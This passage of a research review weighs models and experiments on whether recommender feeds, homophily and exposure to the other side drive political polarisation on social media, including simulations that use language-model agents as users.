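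The equations also show how long extra contact can last before it causes a permanent split. At p = 0.2, the boundary between recovery and a lasting split passes through a point where 99.5% of one clique and 72.2% of the other support the tram. So if one clique is almost unanimous when contact falls, the outcome depends on whether support in the other is above or below roughly 72%. Extra contact could therefore be harmless in brief bursts far apart, while the same amount in one long block could cause a permanent split.

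Krueger and colleagues suggest that filter bubbles might help preserve agreement by reducing contact between hostile groups. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every link between the groups is hostile. *Opinion Evolution in Divided Community* (Weron and Szwabiński, 2022) shows this through a comparison with two older models of linked groups. In those models, people conform to everyone they meet, and adding links between the groups makes a split unstable. So whether more contact causes a split or ends one depends on how people respond to the other group.

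The model leaves out several things that might soften the result. Nobody in it can be undecided or mildly in favour, so it cannot test gradual exposure. Nobody can leave their clique, and fans of rival clubs cannot become friends. The model also assumes the groups are already separate, although disagreement may have separated them.

### When some people decide for themselves

People sometimes ignore both their friends and their opponents. *Impact of independence on polarization of opinions* (Szwabiński and Weron, 2019) adds this possibility to the model. With probability h, the person whose turn it is ignores her neighbours and decides by coin toss whether to change her opinion.

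Small amounts of independence make people more vulnerable to group hostility. The table shows how many cross-links it takes to break an initial agreement when q = 4. The simulation had 200 people, while the equations describe infinitely large groups.

| Independence (h) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold L in the simulation | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
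| Threshold L in the equations | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Random dissenters break the unanimity inside each clique, so a person who has drifted away from her group is less likely to meet the unanimous opinion that would bring her back. In the simulation with h = 0.2, almost any contact between the cliques split them. The wide margin between the blog network and the threshold therefore disappears if people act on their own even a fifth of the time.

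If people act independently even more often, the split also disappears. At h = 0.5, for example, Weron and Szwabiński found that both cliques end up with evenly mixed opinions, with neither agreement nor polarisation. But if people then stopped acting independently so often, the groups would again meet with mixed opinions, which usually leads to polarisation.

"Independence" here is random, like a coin toss. Someone who thinks for herself about a tram line responds to evidence, and other people may respond to the same evidence in the same way. The results in the table are about random noise, so they don't show that independent thinking divides people.

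### Three ways to fill a feed

In the double-clique model, a view repels people because of who holds it. Ruben Araújo's *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* instead makes repulsion depend on how far apart two opinions are, and adds a recommender. Opinions run from −1 to +1. A person moves towards posts less than 0.3 away from her own view, ignores those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and moves away from those further off. She also meets people offline, where only opinions close to her own affect her.

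Each simulated feed has ten places, and the platform fills them by one of three rules:

- **Neutral:** the platform ignores opinions.
- **Similarity-driven:** the chance of showing a post falls steeply with its distance from the user's view.
- **Controversy-seeking:** the platform favours posts about 0.8 away from the user's view.

Offline contact soon sorts the population into blocs. The analysis then considers two equal blocs, at +y and −y, and gives the speed at which each moves towards its extreme:

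dy/dt = 2αληp(y)y

Here α is how quickly people change their opinions in general, λ is the share of their attention that goes to the platform, and η is the strength of repulsion. The distance between the blocs is 2y, so the push grows as they separate. The share of the feed that comes from the other bloc is p(y), the only term the platform's rule changes. The equation applies once the blocs are at least 0.9 apart.

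Araújo's main comparison uses α = 1, λ = 0.6 and η = 0.4. The table gives the other bloc's share of the feed when the blocs are at ±0.6, about where they first form, and when they are at the two extremes. The last column gives the average distance of opinions from neutral after 80 units of time.

| Rule | Opponents' share of the feed at y = 0.6 | Opponents' share of the feed at y = 1 | Final mean extremity |
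|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Controversy-seeking | 99.8% | 0.005% | 0.95 |
| Similarity-driven | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0.79 |

The neutral feed drove the groups furthest apart because half of its posts always came from the other side. The controversy-seeking feed separated them twice as fast at first but then almost stopped. Once the blocs were near the extremes, opposing posts were so far from a user's views that posts from the user's own side were closer to the platform's target distance. The similarity-driven feed hid most of the posts that would have repelled people.

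It only delayed the outcome. The right-hand side of the equation is positive whenever any opposing posts get through, so the blocs keep separating under all three rules. With the settings in the table, the equation gives about 2 units of time for the neutral feed to push the blocs from ±0.6 to the extremes, and about 850 for the similarity-driven feed. Nothing in the model brings the blocs back together, so a delay is useful only if something else reduces the hostility in the meantime.

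When Araújo switches repulsion off, the ranking reverses. Contact that ignores opinion then merges many small clusters into a few, while a similarity-driven feed keeps clusters apart, so their members do not see the disagreement between them. With repulsion on, the neutral feed remains the most polarising on average at every strength and threshold tested. The difference between the other two feeds becomes too small to distinguish from random variation when repulsion begins only at a distance of 1.3.

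The model can reproduce the result of a Twitter experiment in which Republicans became more conservative after seeing liberal posts for a month. But Araújo does not fit the model to data, describes repulsion as a contested assumption, and uses the model to explore its consequences.

### Do people move away from their opponents?

The two kinds of model require different evidence, because Araújo's assumes that people move away from opinions far from their own, whoever holds them, while the double-clique model assumes that people move away from the other group's opinions, even when those match their own.

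Several older studies reported repulsion, but Mäs and Flache found in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* (2013) that the designs of these studies often allowed other explanations. In some experiments, participants saw the opinions of both another group and their own, which included members more extreme than themselves. Participants who became more extreme might have been moving toward their own group's opinions rather than away from the other group's.

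Other studies did not account for general changes in opinion. In one, expectant mothers heard a favourable description of breastfeeding from someone whose skin colour was either similar to theirs or different. A week later, mothers who had heard it from someone with a different skin colour viewed breastfeeding less favourably than before. But all the mothers might have become less favourable that week, and the speakers with similar skin colour might have counteracted the trend.

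*Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments designed to avoid these problems. In the first, 89 sociology students in Groningen gave their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw one other person's opinion on one issue and gave their own again. They repeated this seven to nine times with new people and issues.

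On average, the further another person's opinion was from a student's own, the more the student moved towards it. The estimates imply that a student who started 50 points away moved about 10 points closer. Students moved away mainly when they already nearly agreed with the other person. Those moves mean little, because when a student fully agrees with someone, any move is a move away. The study found no distance beyond which students moved away on average.

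In their second experiment, a hundred students exchanged opinions in pairs, and before some of the exchanges they were given a reason to dislike their partner, for example that he had betrayed them in a game or had chosen to send them an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, students moved away from it in 8.7% of these exchanges, compared with 7.4% of ordinary ones. They moved towards it in about a third of both.

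This is good evidence against repulsion by distance alone, but weaker evidence about hostile groups. The unpleasant information lowered the average liking score only from about 60 to 57 out of 100, so most students did not dislike their partners much. Takács and colleagues also avoided any mention of groups. Nobody in the experiment was a rival fan or a supporter of the other party, the kinds of people the double-clique model describes.

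In the second experiment, students liked a partner less the more the partner's opinion differed from their own, and at the largest differences the predicted liking score fell below the neutral point. So the same contact that brought opinions closer together also made people like each other less. Contact could reduce ideological polarisation while increasing affective polarisation, and neither model would show this because both track only opinions.

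*Polarization on Social Media* (2024) tested the question in a setting closer to a real feed. The researchers recruited Dutch Facebook users interested in politics and showed 199 of them posts for or against spending on development aid and tax deals with multinationals. Most people moved towards the argument they read. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that readers start to move away from a post's position only when it is about 80% of the scale from their own. The researchers call the evidence for this repulsion weak.

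On a scale from −1 to +1, 80% of the range is a distance of 1.6, but repulsion in Araújo's model begins at 0.9. The simulated blocs first form about 1.2 apart. With a threshold of 1.6, they would not repel each other, and the neutral feed would no longer drive them to the extremes. Some people may have thresholds well below the average, but it would take many of them to produce the simulated split.

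The wording of the posts had a larger effect than distance. Some versions appealed to fairness and avoiding harm, which earlier research associates with the left, and others to loyalty, authority and purity, which it associates more with the right. According to the estimates, strongly right-wing readers moved away from the fairness-and-harm versions even when they already agreed with the post's position. This looks more like the double-clique rule, since the wording may have told readers which side the writer was on. But a week later, the wording no longer helped explain readers' opinions.

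In a second study of 272 people, the researchers used posts by earlier participants and told readers which party each writer supported. This should have been a better test of hostility between groups, but opinions changed no more among people who read the posts than among people who read nothing. The study therefore shows little influence in either direction. Supporters of the green-left party GroenLinks were overrepresented in both samples, which limits how far the results apply to other voters.

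The researchers then put their estimates from the first study into a simulation of 50 people, each hearing only from those with the most similar opinions. They ran it 10,000 times, and polarisation fell as people heard from a wider range of others. In an earlier version with invented settings, removing bubbles could cause polarisation if people were easily repelled. With the measured settings, repulsion was too rare to outweigh persuasion.

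The best evidence for repulsion comes from following people over time. Tang, Snijders and Flache (2025) argue in *An Empirical and Simulation Investigation of Bounded Confidence and Negative Influence* that laboratory experiments may not show how people influence each other in ordinary life. They used a statistical model to estimate, from repeated observations, how a social network and its members' opinions change together. According to Araújo's summary, the data concern teenagers' taste in clothes.

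One study found that teenagers moved away from dissimilar others. Preliminary results that Tang, Snijders and Flache (2023) presented at a conference suggested the same for music taste among adolescent classmates. Both studies examined influence from people the teenagers knew, which laboratory experiments with anonymous strangers cannot do.

Taste may be a special case, though. A teenager can choose clothes to show that she doesn't belong to a certain crowd, whereas someone's view on a fuel tax also depends on what she thinks the tax would do. Repulsion between individuals can also be too weak to split a population. When Tang and colleagues simulated whole populations with the influence they had measured, opinions became only slightly polarised.

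Groups can polarise without repulsion. In the model by Mäs and Flache, people talk mostly to others like themselves and so hear a lopsided set of arguments, which was one of Sunstein's explanations for the shift in Colorado. That is enough to move the groups to opposite extremes, even though nobody's opinion moves away from anyone else's. A group-discussion experiment with 96 people supported this explanation.

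Two groups can drift apart because contact repels them or because their members hear only their own side's arguments, so the drift alone is not evidence that contact repelled them. Keeping the groups apart would slow the drift in the first case and worsen it in the second.

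## The case that feeds are a minor cause of separation

The arguments for gradual contact and for keeping groups apart both rely on the premise that the feed largely determines who hears whom. A third position is that people mostly sort themselves through the friends they choose, the articles they click on, and the groups they leave because they feel outnumbered.

Homophily is much older than social media. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton wrote about it in 1954. Blex and Yasseri (2020), in *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks*, point out that homophily works slowly offline, where distance and time limit how often people change whom they associate with. Online, a user can drop one contact and add another in seconds, so the same mild preference for similar people could sort a network much faster, even without an algorithm.

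### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

The best-known evidence for this position is more than ten years old. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic studied 10.1 million US users who stated their politics in their profiles. They took 226,000 news and politics stories that users shared between July 2014 and January 2015, and scored each by the average politics of the people who shared it. A story was "cross-cutting" for a liberal if mostly conservatives shared it, and vice versa.

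They then measured how much cross-cutting news remained at each stage between the network and the reader. Ranking made liberals 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than one that matched their politics, and made conservatives 5% less likely. Among the stories that appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting one, and conservatives 17% less likely. The first two rows of the table come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them using these percentages.

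| Cross-cutting share of news stories | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed (approximate) | 23% | 34% |
| Clicked on (approximate) | 21% | 30% |

For liberals, the choice of friends accounts for almost all of the fall in cross-cutting news. For conservatives, friends and clicks matter about equally. Ranking removes only one or two percentage points for either group. Facebook's figures from the time, reported by AFP (2015), are consistent with this. Across all users, cross-cutting stories made up 28.9% of the news they saw and 24.9% of the news they clicked on.

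Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to cross-cutting news more than algorithms do. The computational social scientist Sharad Goel told Science News that people do seem to live in echo chambers but that "Facebook's algorithms are not to blame". The evidence for Bakshy and colleagues' conclusion is weaker for liberals, because ranking filtered out slightly more cross-cutting news than their clicks did. The conclusion holds for liberals only if choosing friends counts as an individual choice.

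Some friendships do reflect people's own choices, but people can only choose among those they meet. Facebook ties came largely from school, family and work, which bring together people who disagree. About a fifth of the typical liberal's politically labelled friends were conservatives, and a slightly smaller share of the typical conservative's were liberals. Facebook also suggests friends, so some of the separation attributed to friendships may come from an algorithm too. The effects of ranking and clicking are also hard to separate, because the ranking took account of which sites a user had clicked on before.

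All three researchers worked for Facebook, and users who announce their politics may not resemble those who don't. But the main reason not to apply the study's results to current feeds is that feeds have changed. In 2014 the researchers could treat friends' posts as the available content and ranking as a filter on it. In a feed that takes many of its posts from strangers, the algorithm also selects the available content, so it partly causes the largest step in the table.

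### Audiences that differ by platform

Bakshy and colleagues measured friendships, feed content and clicks. The survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) groups measures of echo chambers in much the same way, into those based on networks, content and behaviour. None of these measures alone can show why a user is isolated. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and noted that observational data rarely establish causes. Experiments on social networks are also limited, because people whose feeds stay the same still hear from friends whose feeds have changed.

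A more recent comparison suggests that much of the sorting takes place between platforms. In *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) collected links to news sites from six platforms around the US elections of 2020 and 2024. They scored each site's politics using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, and scored each user who had shared at least ten posts according to the sites that user linked to.

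They also checked whether some kinds of news attract more than their share of likes, comments and other reactions. If right-leaning sites supplied 20% of a platform's links and received 30% of its engagement, the ratio of engagement share to link share would be 1.5.

| Platform | Politics of users in 2024 | Change since 2020 | Engagement compared with share of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Clearly left-leaning | Almost none | Higher for left-leaning news |
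| YouTube | The most evenly spread | Modest | Higher for left-leaning news in 2024, right-leaning in 2020 |
| Facebook | Two camps | More neutral users | Higher for right-leaning news |
| Twitter/X | Two fairly balanced camps | Fewer on the left, more on the right | Higher for left-leaning news in 2024 |
| Bluesky | Strongly left-leaning | No 2020 data | Lower for right-leaning news |
| Truth Social | Mostly far right | No 2020 data | Roughly proportional |

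Twitter changed the most, with left and centre-left sites falling from 64% of its news links in 2020 to 44% in 2024. The news sites that drew the most engagement on Twitter in 2020 were more like those on Bluesky in 2024 than those on Twitter in 2024. The combined users of Twitter and Bluesky in 2024 had politics much like those of Twitter's users in 2020. Di Martino and colleagues also followed people who stayed on Twitter and found no general drift towards the other side. They infer that the platform's average changed mainly because different people were using it.

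This supports the view that people sort themselves, since no feed moved anyone from Twitter to Bluesky. But the comparison of the combined audiences is qualitative, and the data do not show why people left. They may have disliked the other users, the new moderation rules or what the feed showed them. The engagement ratios also reflect both users' choices and the feed's ranking, because a post near the top of a feed gets more likes than the same post further down. The study counts the links people share, which may be more one-sided than what they read.

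### How a small imbalance empties one side of a group

When some people leave a mixed group because they are outnumbered, the people on their side who stay become even more outnumbered. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling used this mechanism to explain residential segregation. In his model, residents of two types move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. The town ends up almost completely segregated even when everyone is content with 30% of their neighbours being like them.

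Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, adapted the model to online communities such as forums and chat groups. He placed 100 simulated people at random in 20 communities and gave each a fixed opinion, for or against something. The simulation then repeats three steps:

1. It picks one person at random.
2. She meets ten members of her community, also picked at random.
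3. If the share of them who agree with her is no higher than a threshold θ, she leaves for another community picked at random.

No algorithm filters what she sees, and she doesn't look for a community that suits her. Suppose θ is 0.12, so she leaves if none or only one of the ten agrees with her. If s is the share of the community on her side, her chance of leaving is:

(1 − s)¹⁰ + 10s(1 − s)⁹

| Her side's share of the community | Chance that she leaves | Chance that a member of the other side leaves |
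|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 14.9% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 37.6% | Less than 0.001% |

In an evenly split community, hardly anyone leaves. Once chance has reduced one side to 40%, its members are nearly 30 times as likely to leave as those on the other side. Each departure moves the community further down the table, and those who leave add to one side of whichever community they join. Communities average five members, so some are lopsided from the start.

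Communities stayed mixed when θ was well below 0.1. At 0.12 they sorted strongly, and at 0.2 they sorted completely, often within a few steps. The change is sudden because below 0.1 a person leaves only if nobody agrees with her, which has a 0.1% chance of happening in an evenly split community. Just above 0.1, she also leaves if only one person agrees, which makes leaving about ten times as likely.

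The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the people in the model do have a preference. When θ is 0.12, they want at least two of the ten to agree with them. In the model, people who would be content in a community where most members disagree with them can still end up in one where nobody disagrees.

A small early majority can decide which side takes over a community. Törnberg did not vary the order in which people join, but his rule implies that it matters. If supporters of one party fill a new gaming forum first, supporters of the other will tend to leave soon after they arrive. If the same people joined in alternation, the forum could stay mixed for some time.

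Personalisation can slow this sorting. If a platform shows a user more posts by the members of her community who agree with her, she feels less outnumbered and is less likely to leave. For example, if her side makes up 30% of the community but half of the posts she sees, her chance of leaving falls from 14.9% to 1.1%. Törnberg makes this argument but did not simulate it. The community's membership could then stay mixed while cross-cluster exposure inside it fell, because members would see less of each other's disagreement.

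Törnberg does not expect the same cascade on networks where people follow individual accounts, such as X or Facebook. When someone unfollows an opponent, her own feed changes, but her other contacts are no more outnumbered than before. But each left-leaning user who quit Twitter altogether made the remaining left-leaning users a smaller minority, much as in Törnberg's communities, though the link data cannot show whether this made them leave too.

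Blex and Yasseri make the stronger claim that networks of individual ties always split completely, and that a platform cannot prevent this by redirecting ties towards unlike people. In their model, users add ties over time, and a user with a larger share of ties to unlike people is more likely to choose someone similar next. This rule conflicts with their conclusion, because as a user's unlike ties disappear, so does her preference for similar people, and she starts adding unlike ties again. For example, if her chance of choosing someone similar is the square root of her share of unlike ties, that share settles at about 38% when both kinds of tie last equally long. If unlike ties end sooner, it settles lower but above zero. Homophily can therefore sort a network a great deal, but the model does not show that platforms cannot counter it.

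### Whether segregation or polarisation comes first

Two groups can stop listening to each other before or after their opinions diverge. The order matters for any intervention that relies on timing. If the groups stop listening first, a platform has a period when their opinions are still close but the ties between them are disappearing.

In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 users who each follow about 15 others and hold opinions between −1 and +1. The model uses bounded confidence, meaning that a user accepts only posts within 0.45 of her own opinion. In each round, she moves a share α, the strength of influence, of the way towards the average opinion of the posts she accepts. With probability q, she also unfollows one account whose post she rejected and follows the author of a recommended post she accepted.

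Whether opinions or the network split first depends mainly on whether people change their minds faster than they change their contacts. With q at 0.025 and α at 0.05, opinions split first. When α was ten times smaller, the network did. In both runs the platform recommended posts at random, so either order can occur without a personalised feed.

The choice of recommender still affected whether segregation or polarisation came first. One recommender showed users the posts closest to their own opinion, and another showed posts by accounts with which they shared the most connections. Where people changed their minds and their contacts at similar rates, segregation was more likely to come first with the opinion-based recommender, and polarisation with the connection-based one. In some societies where influence was much faster than unfollowing, the opinion-based recommender had the opposite effect.

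The route also affected the population's final opinions. When segregation came first, opinions almost always converged eventually if users could not repost, but a substantial share of populations stayed polarised if they could. In these runs, the opinion-based recommender also made people replace distant contacts a third earlier and led to 54% more closed triangles, in which three accounts are all connected.

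Based on these results, Zhao and colleagues propose that platforms change their recommender as a debate develops. They suggest opinion-based recommendations with fewer reposts early on, when the aim is consensus, and connection-based recommendations later, when clusters are becoming rigid. This is a form of sequencing, in phases rather than post by post. However, each of their simulations used the same recommender throughout, so they did not test switching between them. The model also has no way to break up entrenched clusters, and they have not yet fitted it to data from a real platform.

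### Six changes to a simulated platform

All these models represent people as numbers that follow a formula. Since about 2023, researchers have also built simulated populations using large language models. A program gives the language model a short description of a person and some posts, and the model predicts what that person would do. These simulated users can respond to tone and argument as well as to distance.

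For *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a small platform with 500 simulated users run by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The users' politics, ages, incomes and religions came from real respondents to a US election survey. Over 10,000 steps, users could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't.

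The users sorted themselves by party. One measure of this is the E–I index, where E is the number of ties between groups and I the number within them:

E–I index = (E − I)/(E + I)

On average over five runs, only about 8% of ties crossed party lines (an E-I index of −0.84). The most-followed tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers, and more partisan users attracted slightly more followers and reposts.

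Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, in stronger forms than a real company would be likely to accept.

| Change | Effect on ties across parties | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time, not popularity | No improvement | Attention spread much more evenly, but partisan users gained influence |
| Show popular posts less | No measurable effect | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
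| Show more posts from the other party | Little effect | Little effect |
| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | E–I index rose to −0.74 | Partisan users lost much of their advantage, but attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect | Users followed and reposted somewhat more |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect | Little effect |

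Even in the best result, only about 13% of ties crossed party lines. Chance may partly explain that result, since one of the five runs of the unchanged platform also had an index of −0.74. The fourth change resembles bridging-based ranking, but it used a program's score of a post's wording rather than approval from people who usually disagree.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems arise even without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement. Their unchanged platform does not show this, because half of every timeline was posts picked for popularity. The time-ordered feed is better evidence, because it removed the popularity ranking and users were just as segregated.

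The likely reason is that reposts also affect who follows whom. Users discover strangers through the reposts of people they already follow, then follow some of those strangers, so partisan reposting leads to partisan ties. The study measures only who follows whom and who gets attention, so a feed could polarise users' opinions without affecting any of its results.

### When recommendations bring more exposure

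*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, October 2026) did track opinions, and its results are less favourable to recommenders. The study simulated 100 users discussing remote work. At each of 200 steps, one user wrote a post, and a language model determined how each recipient's opinion changed.

Without recommendations, only a user's direct contacts saw her posts. The researchers added recommendations either by creating new ties before the discussion began or by showing each post to four extra people. They chose the ties and the extra readers by shared contacts alone or by a method that also favoured similar opinions.

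Users became highly polarised even without recommendations. Polarisation was measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, which can be at most 1. Without recommendations, it ended at 0.64 on average. All four kinds of recommendation raised it, by between 0.05 and 0.12.

Recommendations also increased the number of people who saw each post. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run at the number of exposures that the network without recommendations had reached after 200 steps, polarisation was between 0.68 and 0.72. The largest gap fell from 0.12 to 0.08, and the smallest from 0.05 to 0.04. Part of the apparent effect of recommendation therefore came from people reading more posts. The remaining gaps are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs.

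Tests of the order of exposure can mislead in the same way. Suppose a platform offers two groups the same 40 articles about a fuel tax. One group starts with the mildest and reads all 40, while the other starts with the most hostile and stops after 15. If the first group ends up less polarised, the cause could be the order or the 25 extra articles.

Comparing both groups after 15 articles would equalise how much they had read, but they would have read different articles. Excluding everyone who gave up would leave only the most patient readers of the hostile articles. A clean test of order has to ensure that everyone reads the whole set, or at least count those who stop early.

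The matched comparison in the simulation removes one alternative explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of order either. The runs with recommendations reached the limit after about 113 posts on average, compared with 200 without. Users in those runs had therefore seen fewer different posts, and each post had reached a larger audience made up of different people. These differences could also explain the result.

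In some runs, very large numbers of recommendations produced less polarisation than moderate numbers did, perhaps because they reached people who disagreed.

### How far simulated users stand in for people

Another recent experiment shows how much the language model itself can affect such results. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) let 1,000 simulated users choose their contacts and try to persuade them about party loyalty, gun control and abortion. At the start, 40% were neutral on each issue. By the end, 22.5% were neutral about the parties, 5.1% about abortion and 0.4% about gun control, and the rest had formed two camps with few ties between them.

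The left-leaning camp was larger than in real surveys. To find out why, the researchers paired users who already agreed with each other. Right-leaning pairs sometimes switched sides after talking, while left-leaning pairs did not. Some users also contradicted their assigned views, such as a "neutral" user who declared strong support for the Democrats. When the researchers made users check their statements for consistency, the two camps became about equal in size. The population still polarised, so the model's political bias does not explain the split, although it did affect which camp was larger.

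Piao and colleagues also tried to reduce polarisation once the camps had formed. In one test, users received messages only from moderate members of the other side, which is close to the first step of a gradual approach. Polarisation fell by about 2%. Telling users to be open-minded reduced it by 11.8%, but this means little for a real platform, which cannot instruct its users this way. The test with moderate opponents began after the split, so it does not show what the same messages would have done earlier.

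Simulated users may also move away from their opponents too often. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that after a message from the other side, the simulated users moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. The students in the Groningen experiments moved away from a partner's opinion far less often. The topics and scales differ, but a gap this large suggests that a simulated population could polarise where people would not.

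The agents do better on some simpler questions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include a researcher at Meta, describes a simulation in which 13,835 users saw real posts from X. Adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study of people. Moving the news to the top of the feed had a larger effect than adding more of it. The comparison with people covered only the added news, and these results are about engagement with news, not polarisation.

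In *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) asked 122 participants to spend ten minutes discussing universal basic income on what looked like an ordinary social network. All the other users were language-model agents. Some participants joined a heated debate between extremes and others a moderate one, and 30%, 50% or 70% of the posts they saw favoured universal basic income.

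Neither the tone of the debate nor the mix of posts moved opinions significantly in one direction. Views changed more in the heated debate, by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.25 in the moderate one, but some people became more favourable and others less. People also rated the heated debate as far more polarised and emotional.

The clearest difference between the human participants and the simulated agents was in when they commented. In an earlier simulation without human participants, agents commented almost four times as much when the debate was polarised, whereas the human participants commented more when it was moderate. Donkers and Ziegler suggest that moderate discussion suits people who are not polarised. Most participants began with views near the middle of the scale, while the agents in the polarised simulation began near the extremes, so starting opinions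 may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would give the agents the participants' starting opinions.

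## What happens when people are shown more of the other side

Only experiments on people can settle whether cross-cluster exposure attracts them, repels them or leaves them unmoved.

Since 2017, researchers have tested this in several large trials on social media. They randomly divide volunteers into groups, change what some of them see, and compare the groups' survey answers. They usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and an effect of 0.11 would move them to about the 54th.

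### Republicans who moved away

The best-known evidence of repulsion on social media comes from Twitter in late 2017. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted. Participants could earn up to $18 more through weekly quizzes that checked whether they were reading the posts.

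The researchers measured political views with ten policy questions, on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) more conservative than those who did not. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.008). Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal than those who did not, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45).

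These averages include people who turned the offer down. Bail and colleagues estimate a much larger shift, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. The difference is mostly a product of the method, which attributes the whole effect to the people who count as having complied, so the estimate rises as that group gets smaller. It is therefore weak evidence that people who read more moved further.

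It is also unclear what the Republicans were reacting to. The account showed them more political messages overall, as well as more liberal ones, and perhaps more messages from women and ethnic minorities. Most of the messages came from prominent figures, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues could not rule out any of these explanations, and they warn against applying the result to people who rarely use Twitter or support neither party.

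### Feelings that improved slightly

A few months later, a larger trial on Facebook found no such backlash. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, recruited 37,494 US users through advertisements in February and March 2018. Levy invited some to subscribe to up to four conservative news outlets, such as Fox News, and others to subscribe to up to four liberal ones, such as MSNBC. A control group received no invitation. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet, though nobody was paid to do so.

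Over two weeks, people invited to subscribe to outlets from the other side saw 31 more posts from those outlets than the control group did, a modest change given that the average member of the control group saw 2,335 posts. Even so, the invitation raised visits to the outlets' websites by 79%, from 1.7 to about 3.

About two months after the invitation, 17,635 people answered a final survey, which included a "feeling thermometer" for rating each party from 0 to 100. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other was 0.58 degrees smaller among those invited to follow opposing outlets than among those invited to follow like-minded ones. On a broader index of feelings about the parties, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.06 among people who subscribed. Opinions on issues and politicians hardly differed between people invited to follow liberal outlets and those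 invited to follow conservative ones (0.005 standard deviations). Levy found no sign that liberals or conservatives had shifted their opinions away from what they read.

The comparison with the control group is less reliable because that group's members were more likely to answer the final survey. It suggests that opposing news improved feelings, rather than that like-minded news worsened them, but after a cautious correction for the missing answers, the result is also consistent with no effect.

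The largest recent trial supports the same conclusion. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were in a control group and the rest each received one of five changes to their feeds. The change closest to a test of cross-cluster exposure, which 1,444 people received, added news on topics that matched their interests, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

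Affective polarisation fell by a statistically significant amount among people who received the extra news. Across all five changes combined, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05), and the thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees. According to Stray and colleagues, that gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so a 1.5-degree fall offsets about two and a half years of growth.

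Unlike ordinary posts, the inserted news was both factual and politically varied, so its effect may have little to do with hearing the other side. The changes also reached people only on desktop computers, and the final survey received 3,739 responses. Participants across the five groups reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, which might matter to a company considering such changes.

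### Large changes with little effect

Other trials changed feeds much more than Levy did and found almost no effect. During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over what they published. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these experiments, which studied 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December. For half of them, Facebook ranked everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed.

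| Share of posts seen | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that were neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The researchers then compared the groups on eight measures, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 or more on any measure. They also looked for effects within subgroups of users, such as conservatives or people with little political knowledge, but none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

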